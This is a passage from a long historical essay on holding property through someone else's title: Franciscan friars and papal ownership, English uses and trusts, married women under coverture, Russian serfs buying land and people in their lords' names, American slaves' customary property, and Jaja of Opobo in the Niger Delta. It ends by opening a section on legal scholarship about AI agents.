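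A rich official who feared for his family could also give property to a *waqf*, or religious endowment. In Hanafi law, a valid endowment ended the founder's ownership of the property without making the beneficiaries its owners. Abu Yusuf allowed the founder to keep the income and act as the endowment's guardian. A pasha could thus keep running a row of shops and living on the rents after he no longer owned the shops, and the sultan's officials would find it harder to list the shops as part of his estate.

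## Friars, trustees and married women: property in another's name

Ottoman officials gave up title to protect their wealth, but the Franciscan friars of thirteenth-century Europe did so for religious reasons. Francis of Assisi, their founder, wanted them to live as he believed Christ and the apostles had lived, owning nothing individually or as an order. The monasteries of older orders could own property. The Franciscans still needed houses, churches, books and food, so somebody else had to own these things.

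Money was the friars' hardest problem. Their Rule, in Fordham University's English text, forbids them to receive money "either directly or through an intermediary", but lets their officials ask "spiritual friends" to care for the sick and clothe the brothers. In 1230 the friars asked the pope whether they could send donors to a trustworthy man who would hold the money for them, although Francis had told them in his Testament not to seek special rulings from Rome. Gregory IX replied in *Quo elongati* that the Testament did not bind them, and he resolved the question about money by ruling on whose agent the man was.

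Suppose a widow wants to give the friars ten shillings for winter cloth. The friars name a man to her, she gives him the coins, and he pays the draper. Gregory ruled that this man was the widow's agent, or the draper's, but not the friars', even though they had chosen him. If the friars expected to need other things soon, he could leave the remaining money with a spiritual friend, who would spend it as they thought best. They could ask again if the friend was slow or did not know what they needed.

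By the ordinary tests of agency, the man looks very much like the friars' agent, since they picked him and told him what to buy. But they could not sue him if he kept the ten shillings, because they said the money had never been theirs.

Gregory let the friars use books and furniture but not own them, and other people continued to own the houses they lived in. From 1245 the Roman Church held title to most of what they used, as Töpfer notes. In 1279 Nicholas III confirmed this arrangement in *Exiit qui seminat* and distinguished ownership from several lesser interests. The friars had only the least of these, "simple use of fact", meaning use without any right to it. A dinner guest has the same kind of use of his chair, since he may sit in it but has no claim against the host who takes it away.

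Martin IV completed the arrangement in 1283 with the bull *Exultantes in Domino*. The pope still held title to the order's property, but the order's superiors could now appoint and dismiss the procurators who managed it in the Church's name. A procurator could accept gifts, sell goods, spend the proceeds and go to court.

### The pope who did not want to own

John XXII attacked this arrangement in December 1322, in the bull *Ad conditorem canonum*. He argued that the Church's ownership was empty, because the Church got nothing from the property except lawsuits while the friars used it and disposed of it. He also argued that giving up ownership had not freed the friars from worldly cares, since they worried about goods more than orders that owned things in common did. According to one hostile account, he had already accused a Franciscan bishop to his face of buying and selling without a procurator.

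John XXII also had an argument about things that people use up, which he set out at length in *Quia vir reprobus* (1329). One man can own a house while another lives in it, because the house remains. A loaf is gone once someone eats it, so its owner has nothing left to own. John concluded that use and ownership could not be separated in bread, wine or money, and that whoever consumed such things had to have a share in owning them.

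Bonagratia of Bergamo, the order's lawyer, answered that a horse eats oats without owning them. He delivered a formal protest at the papal court in January 1323, and John imprisoned him for nearly a year. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, appealed to the Acts of the Apostles, where the first Christians share everything and call nothing their own. He added that if John was right, every monk who ate a meal became an owner and broke his vow.

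John had a good reply to this last point. Monks eat bread that their monastery owns in common, so no monk becomes its owner by eating it, and he thought the first Christians had owned their bread in the same way. He also argued that the Franciscans could not say the order as a body had only the use of its bread, because eating takes a real person and a community was a person only in an "imaginary or represented" sense.

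His argument about the loaf is weaker. A host can own the food on the table until a guest swallows it, and the guest needs only permission, which the host can withdraw. The philosopher William of Ockham defended the friars with a similar argument.

The charge that papal ownership was empty is harder to answer, because the friars got the benefit of the property and the popes had little say in how they used it. Yet title still carried some power, because the arrangement depended on each pope agreeing to remain the owner. It had suited the friars for 77 years when John gave up the Church's ownership of what they consumed, which in his view made them owners against their will. After Bonagratia's protest he kept title to their churches, books and liturgical equipment. In 1323 he declared it heresy to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, even in common.

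### A plot of land in Lincolnshire

The friars had reached England in 1224. In London, according to the Franciscan chronicler Thomas of Eccleston, a mercer named John Iwyn bought them a site and gave it to the citizens, so that the city owned the land and the friars could live on it. Some historians have therefore credited the Franciscans with inventing the English use, in which one person held land for another's benefit. Zartaloudis (2012), in *Theories of origin as to the progenitor of the trust*, thinks the friars probably adopted a device that English landholders already had. The word "use" also suggests an origin outside the order, since lawyers trace it to the Latin *opus*, as in "on his behalf", and not to *usus*, the friars' term.

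A petition of about 1420, in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, shows how a use worked and how it could go wrong. Thomas Messynden had land at Healing in Lincolnshire worth £10 a year. He conveyed it to two parsons and two other local men, on condition that they convey it to his son, also called Thomas, when the boy reached 18. The common-law courts then regarded the four men, whom lawyers called feoffees, as the owners. In the usual arrangement, the father went on living on the land, took the profits and told the feoffees what to do with the land after his death.

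Messynden's feoffees refused to hand over the land when his son turned 18, and said they held it for themselves. The son had no remedy at common law, because his father had given them the land. So the son asked the lord chancellor, who was also the bishop of Durham, to summon them to explain themselves, "for God and as a work of charity".

Landowners took this risk mainly because the common law did not let them leave land by will, as Maitland argues in *Trust and Corporation* (1904). A man wanted to pay for prayers for his soul and provide for his daughters and younger sons, but without a use his eldest son inherited all the land.

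He also wanted to avoid feudal dues. If a tenant who held by knight's service died and left a young son, the lord took the land and kept the profits until the son was 21. Suppose the Healing land was held on these terms and the elder Messynden died when his son was eight. The lord would have collected £10 a year for 13 years, or £130. With four feoffees as owners, the lord could not claim these profits when the father died, because the father no longer held the land. When one feoffee died, the other three remained owners, and they could add new feoffees before the last of them died.

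Common-law judges treated the feoffees as the land's owners. In 1464 a feoffee sued the man for whose benefit he held the land, accusing him of trespassing, cutting trees and trampling the grass. The defendant's lawyer said that the feoffee had let his client live there and that the arrangement rested on trust. Justice Moyle told him that this would be a good answer in Chancery, the chancellor's court, but in a common-law court "the feoffee shall have the land".

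Chancery, by contrast, would order a feoffee to do what he had promised, and could imprison him if he refused. By 1425, uses made up two thirds of the chancellor's court work, according to the Ames Foundation's *English Legal History*. Maitland remarked that Chancery and the trust had saved each other, as the court had been struggling to find work it could take without causing resentment.

The chancellors first enforced the use against the feoffee himself, then against his heir, and also against anyone who acquired the land from the feoffee knowing of the use. The beneficiary's position was still weaker than title, mainly because a dishonest feoffee could sell the land to someone who paid for it in good faith and knew nothing about the use. The buyer could then keep the land, and the beneficiary could pursue only the feoffee.

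Secrecy worried buyers too. They might pay the man who lived on the land and seemed to own it, only to learn that feoffees held the title. In 1484 Parliament complained of "secret and unknown feoffments" and let the beneficiary give a buyer good title, even though he didn't hold it himself. The same complaint lies behind present-day rules that make companies name their true owners.

The beneficiary usually gained most from a use. The feoffees did the work and gained little unless they cheated. Lords lost dues, but most were also tenants of someone higher up and could reduce their own dues by the same device. The king had no lord above him, so he could only lose revenue from uses.

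### How Parliament followed the monasteries

For a lord, a monastery was an even worse tenant than a group of feoffees because it never died, married or left a child as heir. Lawyers said that land given to the Church had passed into mortmain, the "dead hand", because the lord would never again collect the dues owed on these occasions. *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (2012) describes decades of complaints from landlords before Edward I acted.

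An earlier ban had covered only religious houses, and their lawyers found ways round it. The 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica mentions abbeys that bought land of which they were already the lords, or took leases for a thousand years. Edward's statute of 1279, translated in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain*, forbade anyone, "religious or other", to bring land into mortmain by sale, gift, lease or any "craft". The immediate lord could seize such land within a year, and if he failed to, the next lord up had six months, so every lord in the chain had a reason to watch his tenants. If none of them acted, the land went to the king.

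After this, an abbey needed a licence to acquire land directly. But Edward had targeted abbeys that acquired land for themselves, so a donor could still convey a farm to a few friendly laymen, who held the title and passed the rent to the monks.

Parliament closed this route in 1391. Anyone who held land to the use of a religious house had until Michaelmas to get a licence or sell the land for some other purpose, or he would forfeit it. The same statute covered guilds and towns, which, like religious houses, did not die.

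Chancery's enforcement of uses created a further difficulty for the friars. As Zartaloudis points out, it gave a beneficiary something like a right to the land, and a Franciscan had vowed to have no such right. Stronger legal protection therefore made it harder for him to claim that he owned nothing. A monk whose house lacked only a licence did not have this difficulty.

Ordinary landowners kept using feoffees until Henry VIII needed money. When Lord Dacre of the South died in September 1533, feoffees held most of his land. He left several manors to his younger sons and told the feoffees to hold the rest until his heir came of age. Juries in Kent and Sussex found that he and his lawyer had made the will to cheat the king of his rights over the heir. The case then depended on whether anyone could leave a use by will.

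The judges met in private in 1535. Five of the eight present thought a man could make such a will. Three thought he could not, and the chancellor, Thomas Audley, and the king's secretary, Thomas Cromwell, agreed with them. One of the five, Justice Port, spoke so quietly that Audley and Cromwell counted him on their side. Henry then ordered the judges to agree, and promised his "best thanks" to those who found the will void. The judges present who had thought otherwise gave way.

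After this, thousands of families could no longer be sure of their own arrangements, which made Parliament easier to persuade, and it passed the Statute of Uses in 1536. Under the statute, when one person held freehold land to the use of another, the law treated the beneficiary as the legal owner. Young Thomas at Healing would have had title without asking anybody for it. But if his father had kept the use for himself and died while Thomas was a child, the lord would have received his £130.

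The statute also took away landowners' power to leave land by will, which they resented, and in 1540 Henry restored much of that power. A landowner could leave all the land he held in socage, which owed no military service, and two thirds of the land he held by knight's service. The king kept his feudal rights over the remaining third.

Some arrangements survived the Statute of Uses and became the modern trust. The statute covered only freehold land, so people could still put money and leases in trust. It also did not apply to trustees with active duties, such as collecting rents and dividing them among several children. By the later seventeenth century Chancery also enforced a second use added to the first. If a landowner conveyed land to Adam to the use of Brian to the use of Clara, the statute made Brian the owner, and Chancery made him hold the land for Clara. Parliament had abolished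 the old feudal dues in 1660, so the Crown no longer had much reason to object.

### What a wife lost by marrying

Wives were by far the largest group of English adults with restricted legal capacity, and for rich families the trust became the main way around the restriction. In theory, marriage made a couple one person, and the husband acted for that person. The wife's money, furniture, stock-in-trade and later earnings became his. Any land she owned stayed hers in name, but he managed it and took the rents while the marriage lasted. She also could not make contracts or take part in lawsuits without his cooperation (Stretton, 2021, *Mary Hockmore's Lawyer*).

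These rules could sometimes protect a married woman. In a case of 1467, a feoffee held land to the use of a woman, who then married. She and her husband sold the land, she received the money, and both of them asked the feoffee to convey the land to the buyer. After her husband died, she sued the feoffee. The chancellor held that she had never consented, since whatever a wife did might be "for dread of her husband". He disregarded the money she had received, because only her husband could have benefited from it. He thought she could also recover the land from the buyer, who had known that she was married.

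Eleven years later, the chancellor applied the same reasoning to a wife who had wanted her feoffees to give her land to her husband after her death, and treated her will as void. This rule protected a wife's inheritance from a husband who bullied her, but only by assuming that she could make no decisions of her own. It must also have made people wary of buying anything from her.

### Four ways round coverture

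A wife could buy food, clothing and other necessaries on her husband's credit, and he had to pay if the goods suited the couple's station and he had not already supplied her properly. This authority gave her no capital. In *Manby v. Scott* (1663), a husband had told certain tradesmen not to sell on credit to his wife, who had left him. They sold to her anyway, and most of the judges held that he owed them nothing. A shopkeeper, like the merchant Callistus in Rome, had to find out what went on inside another man's household.

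She could do much more as her husband's agent. *Gender, Law and Economic Wellbeing in Europe* notes that the doctrine of one person made this easy, since she acted as his representative. She could run an inn, order the beer and collect what customers owed, while her husband owned the profits and was liable for the debts. The husband gained most in law, but a wife who understood the business better than he did could control a good deal of money. The duke of Marlborough was in poor health after several strokes when his wife Sarah sold the family's South Sea shares in 1720, shortly before the price collapsed. Biographers usually put her profit at about £100,000.

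In London and some other towns, a wife could also trade as a *feme sole*, or single woman. The *Liber Albus*, a book of London customs compiled in 1419, applied this to a wife who followed a craft in which her husband "in no way intermeddles". She could sue and be sued alone. If she lost and could not pay, she went to prison, but her creditors could not take her husband's goods. In the example with £300 of debts, he would have lost no more than what he had put into her shop.

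Legal History Miscellany's *Femme Sole Status* (2019) argues that the custom's chief purpose was to protect the husband. Its other limits are consistent with this. Only the wife's trading assets were separate, so anything else she had brought to the marriage still belonged to him (Pearlston 2007). The status also did not let her leave her property by will. But a husband who wanted to be safe from her creditors had to keep out of her business, just as a Roman owner lost least when he knew nothing of his slave's trade. So even if the rule was written for him, it gave him good reason not to interfere in her shop.

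Common-law judges allowed a few wives to act as single women without any such custom, such as those whose husbands had lost their own legal capacity. Barron (1989), in *The 'Golden Age' of Women in Medieval London*, gives the example of a woman whose husband had entered a religious order or sworn to leave the kingdom for good.

Wealthier families usually used a trust. Suppose a father gives trustees £2,000 for his daughter's "separate use" before she marries. At 4 per cent it earns £80 a year, which the trustees pay to her, not her husband, and his creditors cannot reach it. By the eighteenth century Chancery let such a wife spend or invest her separate property much as a single woman could. If she borrowed, the lender could claim on the fund but not on her personally. The fund was rather like a Roman peculium in this respect, although the husband, unlike a slave's master, could not take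 it back.

A wife's father often still controlled her trust property through the terms he had set. From the 1790s, lawyers commonly added a clause that barred the wife from selling or pledging her future income while she was married. This stopped her husband from talking her out of her money, but it also stopped her from using it to start a business. The arrangement gave the wife a secure income and her father the assurance that his money would reach his grandchildren. A labourer's daughter had no such protection, because a trust required property and a lawyer.

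### What wives did with these powers

Wives certainly ran businesses of some size. In the 1310s Queen Isabella bought an embroidered cope for the pope from Rose, the wife of the London merchant John of Burford, for 100 marks (about £67). That was more than six times the yearly income from the land at Healing. Neither Rose's customer nor the duchess of Marlborough's fortune was typical.

The pawnbrokers in *Minding Their Own Business* (2015) were probably closer to ordinary London trade. Elizabeth Carter and Elizabeth Hatchett, both married, lent money together in the early eighteenth century and invested some of what they made. We know about their dealings only because of a long dispute over an inheritance. Wives whose affairs went smoothly left much less evidence, so historians cannot easily count them.

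Lawsuits between husbands and wives give some idea of how often these arrangements failed. According to Stretton, Chancery heard thousands of them between 1500 and 1800. He regards the wives who sued as a significant minority of women in broken marriages. A wife whose husband held all the money had to find a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

A wife's creditors also had to know which legal device she was relying on. *Married Women Bankrupts in the Age of Coverture* shows that when her business failed, whether she could use the bankruptcy process depended on the exception under which she held her property. Two milliners with identical shops could face quite different consequences, and a supplier could not tell from the shops which exception applied to each.

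### The Acts of 1870 and 1882

Parliament began to replace these devices with the Married Women's Property Act of 1870, which let a wife own what she earned from her work or trade, along with certain savings and small legacies. Until then, her wages had belonged to her husband, who could lawfully collect them from her employer.

The Act of 1882 went much further, letting a wife keep everything she owned when she married and everything she acquired afterwards, make contracts, and go to court without her husband. The jurist A. V. Dicey observed that Parliament had extended to the daughters of the poor the protection Chancery had long given the daughters of the rich. The drafters kept Chancery's idea of a fund, so a wife's contracts bound her separate property but not her personally. In 1887 the Court of Appeal therefore held in *Scott v. Morley* that a creditor could not have her imprisoned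 for failing to pay.

A husband lost his claim to his wife's earnings but had less reason to worry about her debts. Wives gained more than husbands, and those whose families had been too poor for a trust gained the most. The economic historian Mary Beth Combs compared couples who married shortly before the 1870 Act with those who married shortly after, and found that the later wives owned a larger share of their household's wealth. Many of the earlier wives had presumably worked in the family shop too, and some had probably run it.

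## Serfs and slaves in nineteenth-century trade

Serfs were peasants bound to a landlord, usually a noble, who could sell them, move them and decide what they owed him. In much of Europe serfdom went with a particular piece of land, and serfs had rights to that land which they could enforce. Broadstreet's *Property Rights, Serfdom, and Institutional Divergence* explains that in Russia serfdom was a personal status. A Russian serf could not legally hold property in his own name or do business with free people, and he had no formal recourse beyond his lord's estate. If he kept his property in his landlord's name, he had no court like Chancery, where an English wife could go if her trustee cheated her.

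Serfs nevertheless built one of Russia's main textile centres at Ivanovo, a village north-east of Moscow that belonged to the Sheremetev family. According to *History of Ivanovo*, Grigory Butrimov opened the first linen works there in 1742, and six years later it was producing about 11,000 roubles' worth of cloth a year. The village later took up cotton printing. The fire of Moscow in 1812 destroyed many of Ivanovo's competitors, and the value of the village's cloth rose from 1 million roubles in 1810 to 7 million in 1817.

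### Buying land and people in a count's name

A decree of 1730 forbade serfs to acquire land or buildings and gave them six months to sell what they had. Another, in 1734, forbade peasants to open factories. From 1818 serfs could found factories if their lord and the interior ministry agreed, but for another thirty years they could not buy the land for them in their own names. Kuznetsova (2015), in *Правовой статус крестьян и Великая реформа 1861 года*, traces these changes and notes that landlords would have lost the most if serfs had had no legal capacity at all, since serfs who could not trade could not have paid their lords much.

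Serfs usually got round the ban by buying in the lord's name. Suppose a count's serf has saved 500 roubles and wants a meadow on a neighbouring estate. The count's office gives permission, the serf pays, and the deed names the count as buyer. The office then signs the meadow over to the serf and files the papers. In law, such land was still the lord's property, which the serf used with his permission (Rozinskaya, 2025). The count held the land much as trustees held land for English families, except that no chancellor could order him to keep his word.

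The arrangement worked well on Sheremetev land. The family owned about 300,000 serfs in 17 provinces. About 3,500 of them lived on its best-studied estate, Voshchazhnikovo, in Yaroslavl province. Tracy Dennison's thesis on the estate, *Economy and society in rural Russia*, finds that serfs there sold, rented out, mortgaged and bequeathed substantial amounts of land. Broadstreet's *The Demand for Extra-Local Forms of Dispute Resolution* reports no recorded case of the lord taking back land that a serf had bought.

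The Sheremetevs also offered their serfs something like a legal system. For a fee, the estate office drew up wills, loans and land transfers and settled disputes between neighbours. Local officials took the depositions, but administrators in Moscow or St Petersburg made the decisions. Serfs increasingly preferred this to the village commune. They accused the commune's leaders of embezzling funds and misallocating land, and the distant administrators had no relatives among the parties.

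The count gained from being trustworthy, since richer serfs could pay him more and every contract brought a fee. He could also wait for these gains, which a small landowner in debt could not. Dennison (2013), in *Contract enforcement in Russian serf society, 1750-1860*, adds that the poorest serfs could not afford the estate's enforcement service and that nobody could appeal beyond the estate. The fees probably excluded only the very poorest, because the Voshchazhnikovo records show that poorer serfs paid them too.

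Serfs used the same device to buy other serfs. Morozov (2019) studied these "bought people" in the market-gardening village of Porechye, which belonged to Count Vladimir Orlov. Orlov's rules let a peasant of good conduct buy workers elsewhere and register them in the count's name. In 1802 the 1,880 peasants of Porechye held 225 such people. By 1834 the number had fallen to 127, and 44 of the village's 392 households held them.

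Most of the 127 were women, who worked in the houses and gardens. Peasants bought many of the men to send to the army in their place. In 1830 a widow named Pelageya Dunaeva bought Avdotya Onofrieva for 324 roubles and agreed to free her after 13 years. Onofrieva could leave after half that time if she repaid half the price. Others had no such agreement. Of the 103 women on the 1834 list, 11 ran away.

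The count's office could take a person away from the peasant who had bought them. In 1808 Anna Ivanova ran away from a peasant named Rudakov, whose wife beat her out of jealousy. The village officials investigated and concluded that Rudakov should use only hired workers because of his wife's temper. They recommended selling Ivanova to another peasant, and the office agreed.

### Dues, fees and the price of freedom

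To do business, a serf paid *obrok*, a yearly cash payment similar to what Babylonian and Athenian slaves paid their owners, plus the estate's fees. If he prospered and wanted to buy his freedom, having his assets in someone else's name became a problem.

Sapozhnikov, a peasant on Orlov's lands, made this discovery in 1829. The count's office charged him 4,000 paper roubles to free him and his family. It added that his own serfs would pass to the count unless he bought them for another 5,000. So the bill came to

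freedom for the family + the family's own serfs = 4,000 + 5,000 = 9,000 roubles

More than half of this was for people Sapozhnikov already treated as his. If he had bought them in the usual way, he was paying for them a second time.

A freed peasant could have similar trouble. Ivan Korolev left serfdom in 1820 and became a merchant in Rostov, but three of his workers, a widow named Tatyana Stepanova and her two daughters, were still legally Count Orlov's serfs. In 1828 they asked for their freedom. Korolev supported them, but Orlov withheld his consent, so they kept working in Korolev's house as Orlov's serfs.

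The sums were far larger at Ivanovo. *History of Ivanovo* says the manufacturer E. I. Grachev paid about 250,000 roubles for his freedom in 1795, but Smith's *Manumission and the Making of a 'Russian Manchester'* dates his release to 1802. No other Ivanovo serf gained freedom for two decades afterwards. Then about a dozen did so within a couple of years in the 1820s, and the agreement the Garelin brothers signed in 1827 became the model for later ones.

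Smith links the change to the young count, Dmitry Sheremetev, who had just taken over from his guardians. In 1824 influential friends pressed him to free an educated serf, Alexander Nikitenko, and he gave in. Smith offers two explanations for what followed. Sheremetev may have come to see serfs as people who could be independent, or he may have wanted the money. The second explanation is better supported, at least for later years, since in 1855 his administration sent a notice to all his estates inviting anyone who wanted freedom to make an offer.

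### What a new lord could do

The Sheremetevs' good record protected their serfs only as long as the family chose to keep it up. Savva Purlevskii, a serf trader in another village, describes what happened when an estate passed to heirs who needed cash in his memoir, *A Life Under Russian Serfdom*, translated by Gorshkov.

Purlevskii dealt in flax and yarn. One summer he and a friend rented an apple orchard and made 800 roubles in two months. When he married at 18, his father-in-law gave him 1,000 paper roubles for the business. He accepted low profits to win regular customers. Dealers first let him pay half in advance and the rest later without interest, then stopped asking for an advance. Like Phormion at Athens, he got credit because merchants trusted him, whether or not the law would enforce his promises.

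In about 1820 a general who had married one of the heirs came to the village and asked the peasants for ten years' dues in advance. They were then paying 20,000 roubles a year, so he was asking for 200,000 at once. Purlevskii heard himself say "No, father. We cannot!" and the others joined in.

The general smiled and left. The heirs then mortgaged the estate's 1,300 serfs at 250 roubles each, which raised 325,000, and ordered the peasants to repay the loan. That cost 30,000 a year for 25 years, on top of the old dues:

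new yearly dues = 20,000 + 30,000 = 50,000 roubles

The average charge per registered serf rose from about 15 roubles to 38. Young men who did not pay would go into the army, and those unfit to serve would go to the ironworks in Siberia. The heirs had borrowed a large sum, using the villagers themselves as collateral, and left them to repay it.

The heirs could do all this without denying that Purlevskii owned his stock and his house. A lord who could raise the dues without limit could take as much of his serfs' wealth as he could find, even if every trader kept his shop. Purlevskii's own share was about 200 roubles a year and his business survived, but he began to ask himself what a serf was, and in 1831 he fled.

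The law forbade peasants to complain about their lord, but they could sometimes challenge his right to be their lord. Stanziani, in *The Institutions of Serfdom*, counts 15,153 cases of illegal bondage before the Senate, the empire's highest court, between 1833 and 1858, and another 22,000 in provincial courts. Cases often took ten years, and nobles corrupted some judges. Russian serfs evidently used the courts more than older histories suggested. Such a suit would not have helped Purlevskii, however, because his lords held him lawfully.

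A decree of 3 March 1848 finally let serfs buy land and buildings in their own names, provided the lord gave certified consent. Because the deed now named the serf, the decree helped serfs whose honest lord might have a dishonest successor, but it didn't help those whose lord refused consent. The government withdrew this right in December 1858.

When the tsar abolished serfdom in 1861, peasants kept their movable goods outright. Land they had bought in a lord's name became theirs only if the lord confirmed it or one of the new local arbitration bodies ruled in their favour. Kuznetsova cites a legal historian who concludes that the outcome depended on the lord's discretion. That seems a little too strong, because the arbitrators gave a peasant with good papers some chance against a lord who denied the claim, though much less to a peasant whose only evidence was a promise from someone who had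 since died.

### Cows and horses in Liberty County

In the American South, slaves bought livestock and sold crops without even a deed in the owner's name. State laws barred them from owning any property. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 forbade them to keep horses, cattle or boats for their own use, and let anyone who found such property seize it. Many owners ignored these rules when it suited them.

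Some slaveholders let slaves hire out their own time. Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, made this arrangement in Baltimore in 1838. He found his own work as a ship's caulker, made his own contracts, and paid Hugh Auld, his master there, three dollars a week whether he had work or not. He also paid for his board, clothes and tools, which brought his costs to about six dollars a week. One Saturday he went to a religious meeting before paying, and Auld ended the arrangement and told him to bring his tools home. Douglass escaped a few weeks later.

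On the coast of Georgia and South Carolina, many planters gave each field hand a daily task, often a quarter of an acre to hoe, instead of making everyone work in a gang until dark. Someone who finished early could use the rest of the day to grow corn or rice and raise chickens and pigs. Over several years, a family could trade pigs for a cow and cows for a horse.

We have evidence of the property that slaves in the American South accumulated because the Union army took much of it. In 1871 Congress set up the Southern Claims Commission to repay loyal Southerners for supplies that soldiers had seized in the Civil War. The commission received 22,298 claims for about $60 million and approved $4.6 million. Claimants had to prove that they had owned the goods, so former slaves and their neighbours testified about who had owned which animal and how the owner had acquired it.

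In articles published in 1982 and 1983, Philip Morgan studied about ninety claims by former slaves in Liberty County, Georgia, which averaged roughly $357. A young field hand commonly sold for well over $1,000 just before the war, so a typical claimant had owned property worth a fraction of his own market price. Paris James, a slave driver, had a horse, a wagon, 8 cows, 16 sheep and 26 hogs. A witness said James had lived more like a free man than a slave.

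The claimants were unusual among slaves. Those who had owned nothing had nothing to claim, and most slaves in the cotton states worked in gangs and had less time of their own. Claimants also had a motive to exaggerate what they had owned, though the commissioners suspected this and cut many of the claims. Even allowing for a lot of exaggeration, the files leave little doubt that some slaves in Liberty County owned livestock and that their neighbours knew it.

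*The Claims of Kinfolk* (Penningroth, 2003) argues that slaves, without law to support their ownership, established it by displaying their property and getting other people to acknowledge it. A man kept his pigs in plain view, marked them, and told people whose they were. Relatives helped raise the animals and could have claims on them too. If a dispute came up on the plantation, the word of people who knew whose pigs they were took the place of a title deed.

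Owners had reasons to respect such claims. Slaves who grew some of their own food cost less to feed, and a man with a horse and eight cows had more to lose by running away. But if the owner moved to Texas or died in debt, a family could lose within a week the property it had built up over twenty years. A dead owner's creditors could have the slaves sold, and a buyer two hundred miles away had no use for their livestock.

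### Simon Gray and the lumber firm

Simon Gray handled much more money than anyone in Liberty County, though most of it was not his. He was a slave in Natchez, Mississippi, whose owner hired him out to Andrew Brown, a lumber dealer, starting in 1835. John Hebron Moore's *Simon Gray, Riverman* (1962) reconstructs Gray's career from the firm's papers.

Gray began as an ordinary worker and was soon leading a rafting crew. From the mid-1840s he captained flatboats that carried lumber down the Mississippi to New Orleans. He gave orders to both slaves and white crewmen, and paid the white men's wages. On the way he stopped at plantations, where he quoted prices, took orders, gave customers credit and collected what they owed. He could read and write, and sent Brown reports from the river.

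Brown paid Gray a regular wage and let him trade on his own account in goods including sand, which Gray carried to New Orleans. Mississippi law forbade owners to let slaves do business as if they were free, but no one seems to have enforced it against Brown's firm, which delivered its customers' lumber on time.

Brown could not watch a boat a hundred miles downstream. He relied partly on the accounts and partly on what Gray would lose by running, including his pay, his position and his family in Natchez. The Roman emperors had relied on much the same things with their cashiers. Gray's owner could have called him back and hired him out to chop wood, but didn't, presumably because Gray earned him more as a captain. Gray disappears from the firm's records in 1863, the year the Union took control of the river, and he was probably free by then.

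### *Hall v. United States*

Gray's sales were legally valid because he made them for Brown. Southern judges readily enforced agreements that a slave made on a white principal's behalf, as Tippett's cases show. A bargain that a slave made for himself was not enforceable, as the Supreme Court confirmed ten years after slavery ended.

A former slave named Hall sued for the proceeds of cotton that the federal government had seized and sold during the Civil War. He claimed the cotton under an agreement he had made while he was a slave. In *Hall v. United States* (1875) the court rejected his claim, citing "an inflexible rule of the law of African slavery" that a slave could make no contract, not even a marriage. Hall had therefore never acquired the cotton, and being free when he sued did not change that.

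In the same decade, the Southern Claims Commission was paying Paris James for his cows. The commissioners asked whom the neighbours, and sometimes the claimant's former owner, had recognised as the owner of an animal, while the justices applied the law of slavery, under which a slave owned nothing. Customary property was worth a good deal as long as everyone nearby respected it, but it became worthless when a claimant had to prove ownership to a court that applied the old rule.

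### The trading houses of the Niger Delta

In the Niger Delta, in what is now southern Nigeria, a slave could end up running the firm that had bought him. The delta's trading towns, such as Bonny, had grown rich by selling slaves to European traders. After Britain turned against the slave trade, the towns sold palm oil, which British factories needed for soap and candles. Delta traders still bought people inland, but kept many of them to paddle canoes and buy oil.

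They organised this business in houses. G. I. Jones, in *The Trading States of the Oil Rivers* (1963), describes the canoe house as a trading and fighting corporation that could man and maintain a war canoe. It included the founder's descendants and the slaves he and his successors had bought, whom the house treated in some respects as kin. The head settled disputes, led the house in war and dealt with the Europeans on its behalf.

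A European ship's agent advanced cloth, salt and guns to the head of the house on credit, which both sides called "trust". The head divided the goods among his traders, who took them upriver by canoe, exchanged them for oil and brought it back. The head took a share and credited the trader with the rest. A slave might start by paddling a canoe, then trade small amounts for someone else, and later get goods of his own to trade. If he did well, he could buy canoes and slaves and eventually lead a branch of the house.

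Most never got that far. They paddled or farmed for life, and the head could sell them or have them killed. But the few who rose could become head of the house themselves, a prospect that no serf or American slave had. When a head died, the leading members chose his successor, and they could choose a man the house had bought.

### How Jaja became head

Jaja was born in about 1821 in the Igbo country, north of the delta. Slavers sold him in Bonny when he was about twelve, and he came to belong to the Anna Pepple house, one of the two strongest in the town. He worked as a paddler and then became a successful oil trader. A former slave, Madu, had led the house in the early 1830s, and his son Alali succeeded him.

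When Alali died in the early 1860s, he owed European merchants between £10,000 and £15,000, according to K. O. Dike's *Trade and Politics in the Niger Delta* (1956). More senior men declined to succeed him because the new head would be responsible for the debts. In 1863 the house chose Jaja. He paid off the debts in about two years and then took over smaller houses that were in difficulty.

This could happen because the wealth belonged to the house. In Russia and the American South, a dead owner's property went to his heirs, however badly they traded, and the courts would help them take possession of it. The general who came to Purlevskii's village had gained his position by marriage. Alali's relatives had no such courts to help them take the canoes from the men who used them, and much of what they could have inherited was debt.

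European credit also favoured the better trader. An agent who had advanced £5,000 in goods wanted the house to have a head who could repay him, and he was likely to stop lending if it picked an idle nephew. Houses competed for his goods and sometimes fought one another, so a weak head could ruin everyone in the house, including the founder's descendants. The descendants therefore had a strong interest in letting an able outsider lead. Russian heirs and American planters had less reason to do so, because the state protected their title whether or not they were good at business.

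A trader who led several canoes also commanded armed force, because the men who paddled them fought in them too. This made him dangerous to rob. The mamluks had used the same advantage to take over the state in Egypt. Armed force was probably not the main reason for Jaja's rise, though, since he was elected to his position at a time when others did not want it.

### Opobo

Jaja could not become king of Bonny, because the kingship belonged to the royal family. He also had a dangerous rival in Oko Jumbo, the leader of the Manilla Pepple house, who also had slave origins. In 1869 their houses went to war. Jaja fared worse and withdrew to the east, where he founded a new town, Opobo, near the mouth of the Imo River. Fourteen of Bonny's eighteen houses joined him.

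Jaja's site lay between Bonny and its best oil markets, so he took much of Bonny's trade with him, along with his people and canoes. By 1870 nobody in the delta could take back what he controlled, and in 1873 the British recognised him as king of Opobo. By contrast, Sapozhnikov had to pay Count Orlov 5,000 roubles to keep his own serfs when he left, and an American slave who escaped usually left his animals behind.

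Jaja taxed British merchants, kept them from buying oil upriver, and began shipping some of his own directly to Britain. When he signed a treaty of protection in 1884, he had the clause on free trade removed. The merchants complained, and in 1887 the acting British consul, Harry Johnston, invited him aboard a gunboat with a promise of safe conduct. Once he was aboard, Johnston told him to go to Accra for trial or face an attack on his town. Jaja went, and the British exiled him to the West Indies. They let him start for home in 1891, but he died on the way, in Tenerife.

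The houses outlived him, but in 1901 the colonial government passed an ordinance that let it punish members who defied the head of their house and arrest those who ran away. A head then needed his traders' support less, because he could call on the British to keep them in the house.

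## Legal scholarship on AI agents, from Roman slave law to companies without owners

Courts in Rome and the American South had to decide who was liable for deals made by enslaved people, whom the law treated as property. Software is also property, and legal scholars returned to the question as programs began to trade.

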